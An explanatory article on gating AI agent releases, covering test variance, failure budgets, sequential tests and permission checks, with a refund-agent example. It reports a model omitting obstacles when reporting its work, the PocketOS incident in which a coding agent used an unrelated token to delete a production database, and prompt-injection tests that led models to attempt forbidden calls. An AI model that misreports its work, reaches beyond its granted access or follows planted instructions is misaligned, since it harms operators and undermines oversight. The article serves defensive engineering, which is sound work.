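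A test by the UK's AI Security Institute ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right, because the tests covered different situations. A score of 0% on a scope test therefore applies only to that test's tasks, and a company about to give an agent access to its payments should not take it as a general assurance.

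OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It had also resumed training its most capable systems after cutting their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had paused that training after an incident in September, which Mint says involved a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test.

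So OpenAI shipped a model with a regression in honest reporting less than two months after withholding another partly for the same reason. The second regression may have been smaller, or other improvements may have outweighed it. Press accounts gave no number for Jain's "bar", so outsiders can't easily tell whether both models faced the same gate or OpenAI made a new judgement each time.

### Gates around someone else's model

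A provider's decision to release a model doesn't settle whether the model suits a particular customer. OpenAI, for example, has no reason to test a customer's `create_refund` tool. Two papers from 2026 propose release gates that the customer can run.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) mainly addresses models that change while keeping the same name. Under its proposal, the customer writes down what the application requires, sorts the tests by type of risk, and sets a separate limit for each category. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on complex database code, as well as some mandatory tests. All of its structured output must have the right format, and its code must contain no security violations. If the model misses any limit, the gate sends the update for review before the customer adopts it.

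The separate limits prevent a gain in one category from hiding a loss in another. The ban on security violations is a hard condition, so a single confirmed violation blocks the release. The 95% limit instead sets a failure budget, the rate of failure that the customer tolerates. For the refund agent, the shop might set a failure budget for clumsy replies but block the release after any payment above the sum owed.

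Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on a small scale. They wrote 25 prompts that asked for code to handle authentication, validate data or produce structured output, and ran them by hand three to five times on seven of Anthropic's Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed stable from model to model while structured output varied, a pattern that an overall score could have hidden. Some newer models returned empty results or failed prematurely, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python.

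In the same trial, one function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have silently changed its infrastructure. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the result about as well. They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and have no method for deciding whether a set of tests covers enough. The models in the trial wrote code and called no tools, so the design remains untested on agents that act.

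The second design has a longer record. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant, still under development, made up of eight cooperating agents. Every change merged into its main code started a set of simulated conversations, some ordinary and some designed to provoke false answers or break the safety rules. To ship, a version had to meet five targets: complete at least 80% of the tasks, keep track of the conversation in at least 90% of the longer research tests, pass at least 95% of the safety tests, cite evidence in at least 80% of the tasks that required it, and deliver at least 95% of its responses within 15 seconds. The gate sent a version that narrowly missed a target to the engineers and immediately rejected one that scored below 70% of any target.

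Over four weeks, Maiorano recorded 38 runs of the gate, covering more than 20 internal releases, while the test set grew from 59 to 133 tests. The gate passed 36 runs and rejected two, each because only half of the relevant answers cited evidence. Ordinary software tests would have passed both versions. The median run took just under seven minutes, and each additional test added about six seconds, which was fast enough for routine use.

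These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The two rejected runs were the first two in the series, so the gate never caught a good version turning bad. Maiorano also uses the gate's own measure of evidence to define a severe failure, so it is unsurprising that a gate without that measure misses both runs. No outside record of harm to users confirms either judgement. The safety measure changed none of the 38 decisions, and the score for keeping track of conversations was 100% every time.

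Maiorano also had two people and another language model assess a sample of 60 cases. The model's verdicts agreed with the gate's only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Maiorano explains that the gate counted delays and messages sent to the wrong agent, which a model that reads only the answer cannot detect, and that the model found poor answers that the gate had passed. If so, a team needs both checks, but the low agreement also suggests that their criteria for a pass were quite different.

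The limits would have to be stricter for an agent that moves money. A version that failed 30% of its safety tests would go to an engineer for review rather than be rejected immediately. That may be reasonable for an assistant in development that answers questions about marketing, but in the shop, some of those failures would mean paying people who had tricked the agent.

### Does a static check have to come first?

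Maiorano's results support letting behavioural tests decide whether a change ships. A toolmaker argues that these tests are too erratic to decide a release alone, and that a static check has to come first. The toolmaker has a commercial interest in static checks, so its argument needs independent support.

A static comparison gives the same result every time and can find a danger that no test happens to trigger. If the payments company adds `update_payout_account`, every refund test may still pass because no customer in the test data asks to change a bank account. The comparison would still show the new tool. Behavioural tests also assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as it would in service, and that assumption is less safe with GPT-6.2 Astra because it is more aware of tests.

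The static check also misses problems. It reports a new line in a prompt, but a reviewer could not have told from the wording of Anthropic's 25-word limit that coding would get worse. It finds no difference when a handler changes but its descriptor stays the same, as in Kim and Kang's Git and DBHub cases. Reading the code may not catch the problem either. Anthropic's caching bug got past both human and automated code review. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change along with the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

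Maiorano's comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because its ordinary tests were unit and integration tests of the software, and nobody compared tool lists or permissions before each release. The two sides are also arguing partly about different failures. Static checks are good at finding problems with what an agent can do, while behavioural tests are good at finding problems with what it tends to do.

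It makes sense to run the static check first, because otherwise a team may spend seven minutes, or several hours for a larger set of repeated tests, on a candidate that a permissions rule will block anyway. The comparison can also help the team choose later tests. For example, once the shop knows that `amount` has become optional, it can write a test in which the model is likely to leave it out. A candidate should still go through behavioural tests even if the comparison finds no problems.

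For tools on another company's live server, when the checks run matters more than their order, because a supplier's update does not trigger the shop's release gate. OpenAI's daily scan helps only partly because it compares definitions. To catch the new default in `create_refund` before a customer does, the shop would have to use a test account to run its refund tests against the supplier's current server every day, even when no one had proposed a release.

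## How can a gate decide when the same test sometimes passes and sometimes fails?

If the shop runs its refund tests against the supplier's server every day, a test that passed on Monday may fail on Tuesday even though nothing has changed. Engineers call such a test flaky. In ordinary software, they tend to blame the test and run it again. But an agent may pay the correct sum on most attempts and the wrong one on a few, in which case both test results are accurate. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, chance in the model's output or a condition in the environment. The gate therefore has to estimate how often the agent fails and decide whether that is too often.

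### Why one run proves little

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The agents combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Depending on the agent, the overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of its ten passes through the tasks. A team that tested each version only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement or a regression.

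Setting the temperature to 0 did not stop results from varying between runs. The model should then always pick the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the pick when two tokens are almost equally likely. In two runs at this setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

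Results for a single task can vary far more than an average over 500 tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on its third. This variation can also distort comparisons between versions. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes one configuration of a coding agent that beat another by 0.054 when each attempted five tasks once. One unusually low score had created that lead. After each configuration had attempted every task three times, the lead was 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero.

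Repeating a test a few times still leaves a substantial chance of a wrong decision. Red Hat, a software company, recommends in *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) sending each query to the agent eight times and requiring a success rate of, for example, 85%, which means at least seven successes. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would pass this test about half the time, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would fail it about one time in five. Red Hat expects some false failures near the threshold and advises teams to set it 5–10% below their target at first. It runs these tests nightly because they are too slow and expensive to run on every change.

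An average pass rate can also overstate the reliability of an agent that has to get many things right. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time completes eight independent tasks in a row only 66% of the time (0.95^8). Bjarnason and colleagues use pass^k for the chance that all of k attempts succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. Red Hat uses "pass@k" for its seven-out-of-eight rule, so it helps to check which definition a report uses. For refunds, pass^k is more useful, because getting the next refund right doesn't help a customer who was paid the wrong amount.

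One of the agents in the coding study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only 0.5% on all five. The figure was higher because the agent solved some tasks reliably and others almost never. A gate should therefore record results for each scenario as well as the average, because a 95% pass rate on every scenario and a scenario that always fails call for different repairs.

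### Hard conditions and failure budgets

A gate can set a hard condition for a failure, so that one confirmed violation blocks the release, or a failure budget, so that only a measured excess blocks it. The choice depends on how much harm one case does, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a deterministic check (one that always gives the same answer for the same evidence) can establish that the failure happened.

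A hard condition needs a check that rarely raises false alarms. Suppose the shop asks another model to spot rude replies, and that model wrongly flags 1% of polite ones. Over 300 runs, it would flag at least one polite reply 95% of the time, so a hard condition on rudeness would stop nearly every release unless a person reviewed each flag. A hard condition on refund amounts avoids this problem because a program can compare the payment with the sum owed.

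| Failure in the invented shop | Can the shop undo it? | Is there a deterministic check? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund larger than the sum owed | Only if the customer returns the money | Yes, compare the payment with the order | Hard condition |
| Store credit instead of a refund | Yes, cancel the credit and pay | Yes, compare the method with the request | Small failure budget |
| An unclear reply | Yes, send another message | No, a person or a model has to judge | Larger failure budget |

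Before a violation blocks the release, someone has to confirm that the payment took place and that the test data were right, because the check that flagged the violation can be wrong. A clean second run is not evidence against the violation, since an agent that overpays once and then pays correctly five times still sometimes overpays.

Passing a hard condition proves much less than failing one. An agent that violates a rule in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a violation. So after 300 clean runs, the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. At 2,000 returns a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 overpayments a day, or $3,000 if each is $150 too much. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

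For payments, it makes sense to also enforce the rule in code. If the handler refuses any refund above the amount owed, engineers can test this check by requesting larger refunds, without waiting for a model to make a rare mistake.

A hard condition also becomes stricter as the team performs more runs. An agent that overpays once in 1,000 refunds has a 26% chance of being caught in 300 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. A team that chooses the number after seeing early results could pass a bad candidate by testing less, so it should fix the number in advance.

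Hard conditions can do harm even when they work properly. If the baseline overpays on one refund in 50 and the candidate on one in 500, blocking the candidate leaves customers with the worse version. Neither version is fit to issue refunds unsupervised, so the sensible response is to require staff approval for refunds under both until engineers have fixed the fault.

### How many runs a failure budget needs

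For failures with a budget, the gate has to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Suppose the baseline succeeds 95% of the time and the shop wants to detect a fall to 90%. It must first choose two error rates. If it accepts a 5% chance of blocking a candidate that is no worse, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall of five points (the test's power), the usual approximation for the number of runs per version is:

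n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two success rates, and z₁ and z₂ are values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen error rates, 1.645 and 0.842. The result is 6.18 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 340 runs of each version. Because the size of the fall is squared, small declines are very expensive to detect:

| Fall in success rate | Runs needed per version |
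|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | About 110 |
| 95% to 90% | About 340 |
| 95% to 92% | About 830 |
| 95% to 94% | About 6,400 |

The difference in the third row is roughly the size of the loss that Anthropic eventually traced to its limit on the length of Claude Code's replies. Jarmak advises teams to plan for the smallest difference that would change their decision, and to write it down before the results arrive. A team that would release the candidate despite a one-point fall does not need 6,400 runs.

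The formula assumes that the runs are independent. The shop could run one return scenario 340 times and learn a good deal about that scenario, but very little about exchanges or damaged goods. To measure the success rate across its customers' requests, it has to spread the runs over many different requests. It can halve the work by reusing stored baseline results, provided that the model and the supplier's tools have not changed since.

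If a gate can only pass or fail a candidate, its verdict after too few runs is a guess. Jarmak argues that an experiment too small to detect the relevant difference should return no verdict. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report from March, applies this idea in a testing tool that can return "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. In one example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its test runs. After 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the results) is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs, but after 200 the whole interval is above 85% and the agent passes.

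### Comparing the two versions on the same tasks

A team can often learn more from the same number of runs by giving both versions identical scenarios, with the same orders and simulated faults. Some scenarios are harder than others, and pairing the runs this way keeps that difference from obscuring the comparison.

Suppose the baseline passes 95 of 100 scenarios and the candidate passes 90. If the candidate fails the same five as the baseline plus five more, their results differ on five scenarios, and the baseline passes all five. If neither version were better, the chance of that would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if the two versions fail entirely different scenarios, their results differ on 15, of which the baseline passes ten and the candidate five. A result at least that favorable to the baseline would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, but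 only the first is good evidence of a regression.

Pairing doesn't remove the model's own randomness, so the team still needs to run each task more than once. Jarmak averaged three attempts at each task into one score per configuration, then compared the configurations task by task. This gave five pairs rather than fifteen, because repeated attempts at one task don't count as separate tasks.

### False alarms across many scenarios

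The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons the gate makes. If it tests 50 scenarios separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a candidate that is no different from the baseline will trigger at least one alarm 92% of the time. Engineers who see an alarm on nearly every harmless release will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

AgentAssay applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole set at 5%. It sorts the scenarios by the strength of their evidence. The strongest has to meet a limit of 0.05/50, or 0.001, the next 0.05/49, and so on until one misses its limit. To detect a fall in one scenario's pass rate from 95% to 90% at the 0.001 level, the shop would need about 850 runs of each version, up from 340 without the correction.

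Pooling the scenarios and testing their average requires fewer runs. But if the pass rate for one scenario out of 50 falls from 95% to 45%, the average falls by only one point, and a pooled test will almost certainly miss it. A reasonable compromise is to pool the low-risk scenarios and test a few important groups separately, applying the correction to that smaller number of tests. Hard conditions don't need the correction, because a confirmed overpayment is not a false alarm, however many scenarios the team has run.

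Inconclusive verdicts accumulate in the same way. AgentAssay passes a set of scenarios only if every scenario passes. If each has an independent 5% chance of being inconclusive, 92% of otherwise successful 50-scenario checks will be inconclusive.

### Stopping a test early

If a team applies an ordinary significance test after every few runs and stops at the first significant difference, false alarms become more likely, because each test is another opportunity for one to occur by chance. The team therefore needs a different way to stop early when the first 20 of 340 runs have gone very badly and finishing the rest seems wasteful.

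Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which AgentAssay uses, is designed for repeated looks. The team chooses an acceptable success rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁. It also chooses α, the chance of blocking a version that succeeds at p₀, and β, the chance of passing one that succeeds at p₁. The gate keeps a running total that starts at zero:

- After a success, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is negative.
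- After a failure, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is positive.
- Pass the candidate when the total reaches ln(β/(1 − α)) or less.
- Block it when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α) or more.

Suppose a sequential test should pass a candidate that succeeds in 95% of runs and block one that succeeds in 90%, with a 5% risk of wrongly blocking and a 20% risk of wrongly passing. The score starts at zero. Each success subtracts 0.054 and each failure adds 0.693, so one failure cancels nearly 13 successes. The gate passes the candidate if the score reaches −1.558 and blocks it if the score reaches 2.773. A candidate that never fails passes after 29 runs, and one that fails its first four runs is blocked.

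On average, the test takes about 80 runs if the candidate succeeds 95% of the time and about 92 if it succeeds 90% of the time. A fixed-size test would need about 150 runs to answer the same question. The earlier figure of 340 isn't comparable because it allows for uncertainty about the baseline, whereas Wald's test treats the 95% as known. Candidates with success rates between these two take longer, and an unlucky sequence can last hundreds of runs, so the team needs a maximum number of runs. If the total is still between the limits when the test reaches that maximum, the result is inconclusive.

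Another approach, from Holmes and Walker (2026) in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, converts any fixed-size test into one that can stop at any time. At each step, it calculates how likely the original test is to find a difference once all the planned runs are in, assuming the remaining runs come from versions that do not differ. It stops when that probability is high enough. In principle, a gate could use this to compare two measured versions without treating the baseline's rate as known.

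### Do AgentAssay's savings hold up?

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 runs with five models, on tasks in online shopping, customer support and code generation. Sequential testing needed 22 runs where a fixed-size test used 100.

However, every run in that comparison passed. When an agent never fails, Wald's total changes by the same amount each time and always reaches the limit on the same run, so the reported average is 22 with zero variation. This is the best case for passing a candidate. The experiment included no regression in the success rate, so it cannot show how quickly the method catches regressions or how often it misses them. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation.

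The figure of 100 is also doubtful. Bhardwaj says it takes about 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point fall in the pass rate with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. That number comes from a formula for testing one version against a fixed threshold, and it applies only to a fall from 95% to 85%. AgentAssay's own formula for comparing two versions gives about 150 runs of each version for that fall, and about 215 for a fall from 90% to 80%. With 100 runs of each version, the shop would catch a fall from 95% to 85% about 77% of the time.

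AgentAssay's rule for blocking also makes the gate less sensitive than promised. It fails a candidate only if the fall in the pass rate is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as the smallest one the team cares about. When the true fall is exactly that size, chance makes the observed fall smaller about half the time. The gate would therefore block about half of these candidates rather than the promised 90%. Most of the others would come back as inconclusive, so the gate would not let them through automatically.

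Bhardwaj estimates that a full check could cost $25,000 to $75,000, based on 50 scenarios, 100 runs of each and $5 to $15 per run. The estimate depends mostly on the price per run, which is an assumption. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents a run, and at that price the same 5,000 runs would cost $150. But those tasks were short, and an agent that works for an hour with an expensive model could well cost dollars per run. At Bhardwaj's assumed prices, 150 runs of each scenario would cost $37,500 to $112,500 for the candidate alone.

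AgentAssay also summarises each run in a "behavioural fingerprint", which includes details such as the tools used, the number of steps and the cost. Bhardwaj reports that these fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass/fail results detected none. But a change in behaviour may be harmless, and every run in this experiment still passed. A changed fingerprint is therefore a reason to read some transcripts rather than to block a release.

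AgentAssay's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing recorded runs and making no new ones. Recorded runs are useful for checking what the baseline has done. But like the stored replies that hid a renamed field, they cannot show what an agent will do with a changed tool, so the shop's records would not reveal the $180 refund. Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression requires new runs of the candidate. The shop can still use its records to see how often the model leaves the amount out, and so work out how many new runs it needs to see the mistake.

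### What to do with an inconclusive result

AgentAssay's gate sends inconclusive results to a person. That reviewer needs the transcripts of the failed runs and the records of what the agent did to the test systems. A reviewer who sees only the percentages the gate used can't judge the result any better than the gate could, and may be under pressure to approve. Huo and colleagues found no accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, so the team also has to decide in advance who may accept the remaining risk.

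If the actions are reversible, the shop can reasonably release the candidate to a small share of traffic and keep counting. At 2% of 2,000 returns a day, the candidate would handle 340 in about nine days. The shop should set the limit for rollback before it starts, and use a sequential test so that it can look at the results every day. This approach would suit a change to how the agent words its replies or looks up orders.

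For irreversible actions, the candidate should not ship on an inconclusive result. The usual test blocks a candidate only if there is evidence that it is worse, and a small test will rarely produce that evidence. The shop can instead require evidence that any fall in the success rate is smaller than five percentage points. If both versions have a true success rate of 95%, about 235 runs of each give an 80% chance of showing this. If the shop reaches its maximum number of runs without an answer, it can keep the baseline or reduce what the candidate may do alone, for example by requiring staff approval for every refund.

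The shop can't keep the baseline if the payments company has already changed its live server. Until the tests are conclusive, the shop would have to remove the agent's access to `create_refund` or have staff approve each call.

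## Which changes in an agent's permissions should block a release?

The shop reduces what its agent may do when it takes away `create_refund` or has staff approve each call. Many releases instead expand what an agent may do, often without anyone intending it. An authorisation regression is a change that lets the agent do something nobody approved for the user, resource or amount involved. For example, the shop's agent might become able to refund another customer's order, send money to an account the customer has never used, or pay $500 when the limit is $200.

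The regression exists even if the agent does none of these things during a test. If the payment system would accept the call, a mistake by the model or an attacker's planted instruction can trigger it later. Engineers can send the forbidden call themselves and see whether the system refuses it, so permissions are well suited to a hard condition for release.

A wider permission is not a regression if the right person approved it. If the shop starts selling in France, its agent will need access to French orders. The gate therefore has to compare the candidate's permissions with both the baseline's and those that the owners of the data and money have approved.

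### Available, allowed, and on whose authority

When a harness offers `create_refund` to the model, the agent can call the tool, but whether it may refund $180 on order 4417 depends on the order and the sum owed. The input schema can't decide this because it checks only that the amount is a number. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls the control over which tools an agent has "capability gating" and the decision about each call and its arguments "per-call authorization".

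Engineers also have to ask whose authority the call runs under. Suppose a customer asks the agent to refund order 4418, which belongs to someone else. The agent's calls run under the shop's credentials, which can refund any order, so if the payment system checks only those credentials, it will issue the refund. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 article by N. Hardy for a program that wrongly uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. To prevent this, the handler has to check the customer's right to the order as well as the shop's right to make refunds.

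A release can create a confused deputy without changing any tools. If the harness vendor replaces separate credentials for each customer with one shared account, every refund in the existing tests will still work. The flaw will show up only in a test where one customer asks for another's money.

### How PocketOS lost its database

According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described the deletion in a public statement (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

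The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found that some credentials did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk space that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a secret string that authorises requests, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion, which Crane said took nine seconds, removed the production data and the volume's backups.

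When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, unless the user asked for them, and described deleting a volume as far worse. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it, but Crane confirms that the rule was consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and his own project's instructions. The quoted rule covered Git commands, not requests to Railway's API, so it did not forbid the deletion outright. Even a rule that did would have worked only if the model followed it, whereas the API could have rejected the request regardless.

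Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disagrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that tokens could already be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, but the token in this incident had access to the entire account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The limits he lists restrict where a token works but not which operations it may perform there. Even with the narrowest scope, a token for managing the production site's domains might therefore have been able to delete the production volume.

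Reports differ on how much data PocketOS got back. Techzine reported that recent months' data could not be fully recovered, probably based on Crane's first statement. When he wrote it, his newest usable backup was three months old and Railway had not yet told him whether it could recover newer data. Abdelwahab later said that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data". Railway's account is better supported, because Crane agreed that the data was back. He told his followers that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in, Good Morning America reported.

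Before the incident, customers could recover a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through Railway's dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay limits the damage from a wrong deletion, but it doesn't restrict who may delete what, and it covers only some ways of losing data. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables with a database command asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply called this a very different scenario, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a volume through Railway's own API.

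The permissions of PocketOS's agent changed without a new release when someone left a powerful domain token in a file the agent could read. A comparison of tool lists would have missed this because the agent sent its request from the command line. A list of an agent's permissions therefore has to include every credential it can reach. Engineers could have found the problem by using the token to try to delete a disposable volume, because the deletion would have succeeded.

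Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server as a safer route for agents, partly because its tokens are short-lived and users choose which projects it can reach. Both measures should help. He also argues that an agent cannot "go rogue" there because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. However, an agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and one that can run commands may be able to bypass the server.

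### A disputed outage at AWS

Amazon says a badly configured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) also caused an outage at AWS in December 2025. It describes the outage as a brief interruption to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and blames user error, not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

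According to The Standard, the Financial Times had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, which Amazon says never affected AWS. Amazon has not confirmed what Kiro did, but CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that AWS called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

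The dispute over blame matters little for a release gate. Amazon argues that the role could have led to the same outage with any developer tool or with manual changes. If so, engineers can test the role without Kiro. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, a safeguard that applies however the change is made.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Many teams build their harness from a framework of ready-made parts and may assume that the framework enforces permissions. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of specific versions of three frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. Mellafe Zuvic was checking whether, by default, anything in the code compares the values in a model's call with a policy before the call takes effect, and refuses the call if it fails that check.

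None of the three does. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs it. LlamaIndex also finds the tool by name and runs it. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the types of action and the key's permissions, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks or approval steps, so Mellafe Zuvic describes these as design choices that leave checking to the developer, and does not claim to have found a software vulnerability. The audit did not cover any checks that Stripe's servers may perform.

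The gap matters more with some models than others. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, and the 15 flagship models did so in 18.9%. These figures count every attempt, whether or not any system would have carried it out.

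The scores behind these averages range from 1.000 for GPT-4o mini to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and some flagship models also scored high. One researcher wrote all the attacks, and the averages have no confidence intervals, so the threefold gap is only a rough guide. Still, a shop that switches to a cheaper model could see many more forbidden calls without changing any permission, and a missing check that had rarely mattered would then start to cost it money.

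Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is SCOPEGATE, a program between the model and the tools that checks each call in five stages. The shop examples are invented.

| Stage | What must be true | A refund call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | The agent calls `update_payout_account`, which nobody has approved |
| Authorisation | Restricted arguments have approved values | The money would go to an unknown account |
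| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number from zero up to a set limit | The agent asks for $500 when the limit is $200 |
| Idempotency | The harness supplies an identifier by which the service can recognise a repeated request, if the policy requires one | The identifier is missing |
| Default deny | The call has passed every stage without an error | The checking program crashes |

People must write the policy, and the model must not be able to change it. If the model could add approved accounts, planted text that changed the call could also make the model change the policy.

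SCOPEGATE would stop the shop's original mistake, because a missing amount is not a finite number. But if the model specified a $180 refund for a $30 return, the call would pass under a $200 limit, because the limit is fixed for the tool while the amount owed varies by order.

To test the design, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code carried out the call on a mock payment system, but SCOPEGATE refused it. SCOPEGATE also refused all 48 forbidden calls in a prepared set, including calls with invisible characters in account names, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. A model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried to get around it made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, all of which failed.

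An earlier version of SCOPEGATE accepted NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero, as an amount. Testing whether NaN is greater than a limit always returns false, so a rule that only refuses amounts above the limit will accept it. The corrected rule accepts an amount only if a check confirms that it is within the range.

The same researcher designed the control, the policy and most of the attacks, so the perfect scores show only that SCOPEGATE handles the cases tested. The evidence that it allows legitimate work is even weaker. It refused none of ten legitimate calls by two models, but that result would be unsurprising even if it normally refused one in five.

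### When the data behind a decision may be wrong

The handler has to look up the order to limit each refund to the sum owed, but the record it gets back may be out of date or belong to something else. In *CAGE*, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) propose a check that allows an action only if it would be safe for every plausible version of the data.

In their example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record is labelled as a credit check, for which the policy allows scores up to 0.60. But the label may be out of date, and the score may have come from a sanctions screen, for which the limit is only 0.52. The score may also have risen by up to 0.10.

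Checking these errors separately finds no problem. If only the score is wrong, it could be as high as 0.56, which is below the 0.60 limit. If only the label is wrong, the score of 0.46 is still below the 0.52 limit. If both are wrong, the score could reach 0.56, which exceeds the 0.52 limit. CAGE checks the combinations, finds the unsafe one and sends the transaction to a person.

The same structure exists in real rules. Income limits for French social housing vary by zone, so an error in the zone can combine with a small error in income. Delattre and colleagues generated 1,773 cases in which either error alone was harmless but the two together were harmful. A check of the recorded values approved all of these cases, while CAGE approved none. Because they chose the cases to have this property, the result doesn't measure how often it occurs. They also searched for documented examples in agents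 already in use and found none.

Because CAGE is cautious, it leaves many decisions to a person. The version that works directly from a written policy cleared 57% of decisions without a person on ordinary records from a set of card transactions, and 46% on a second set of data. Versions that learned the policy from examples cleared between 2% and 14%.

The guarantee also depends on how fresh the data is. In the card data, a record about ten seconds old could already differ from the current one by more than the allowed 0.10. As Delattre and colleagues let the records get older, the whole system's wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. They recommend fetching the data again as part of the decision, which for the shop would mean reading the order just before paying. So for a release gate, a longer cache time can be an authorisation regression even if every permission stays the same.

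### Comparing permissions and sending forbidden calls

The release check starts with a comparison of permissions before and after the change. For the shop's refund agent, the rules might look like this:

| Difference in the candidate | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| A new tool that can move money or change records | Blocks until the owner of those systems approves it |
| A credential that reaches more orders, accounts or environments | Blocks until the owner of the data approves it |
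| A higher refund limit | Blocks until the finance department approves it |
| A missing approval step, or one tied to a tool name that no longer exists | Blocks until someone restores it or approves its removal |
| One shared account in place of a credential for each customer | Blocks until the handler demonstrably checks the customer's rights |
| A narrower permission | Lets it pass, and leaves other tests to show whether the agent can still do its job |

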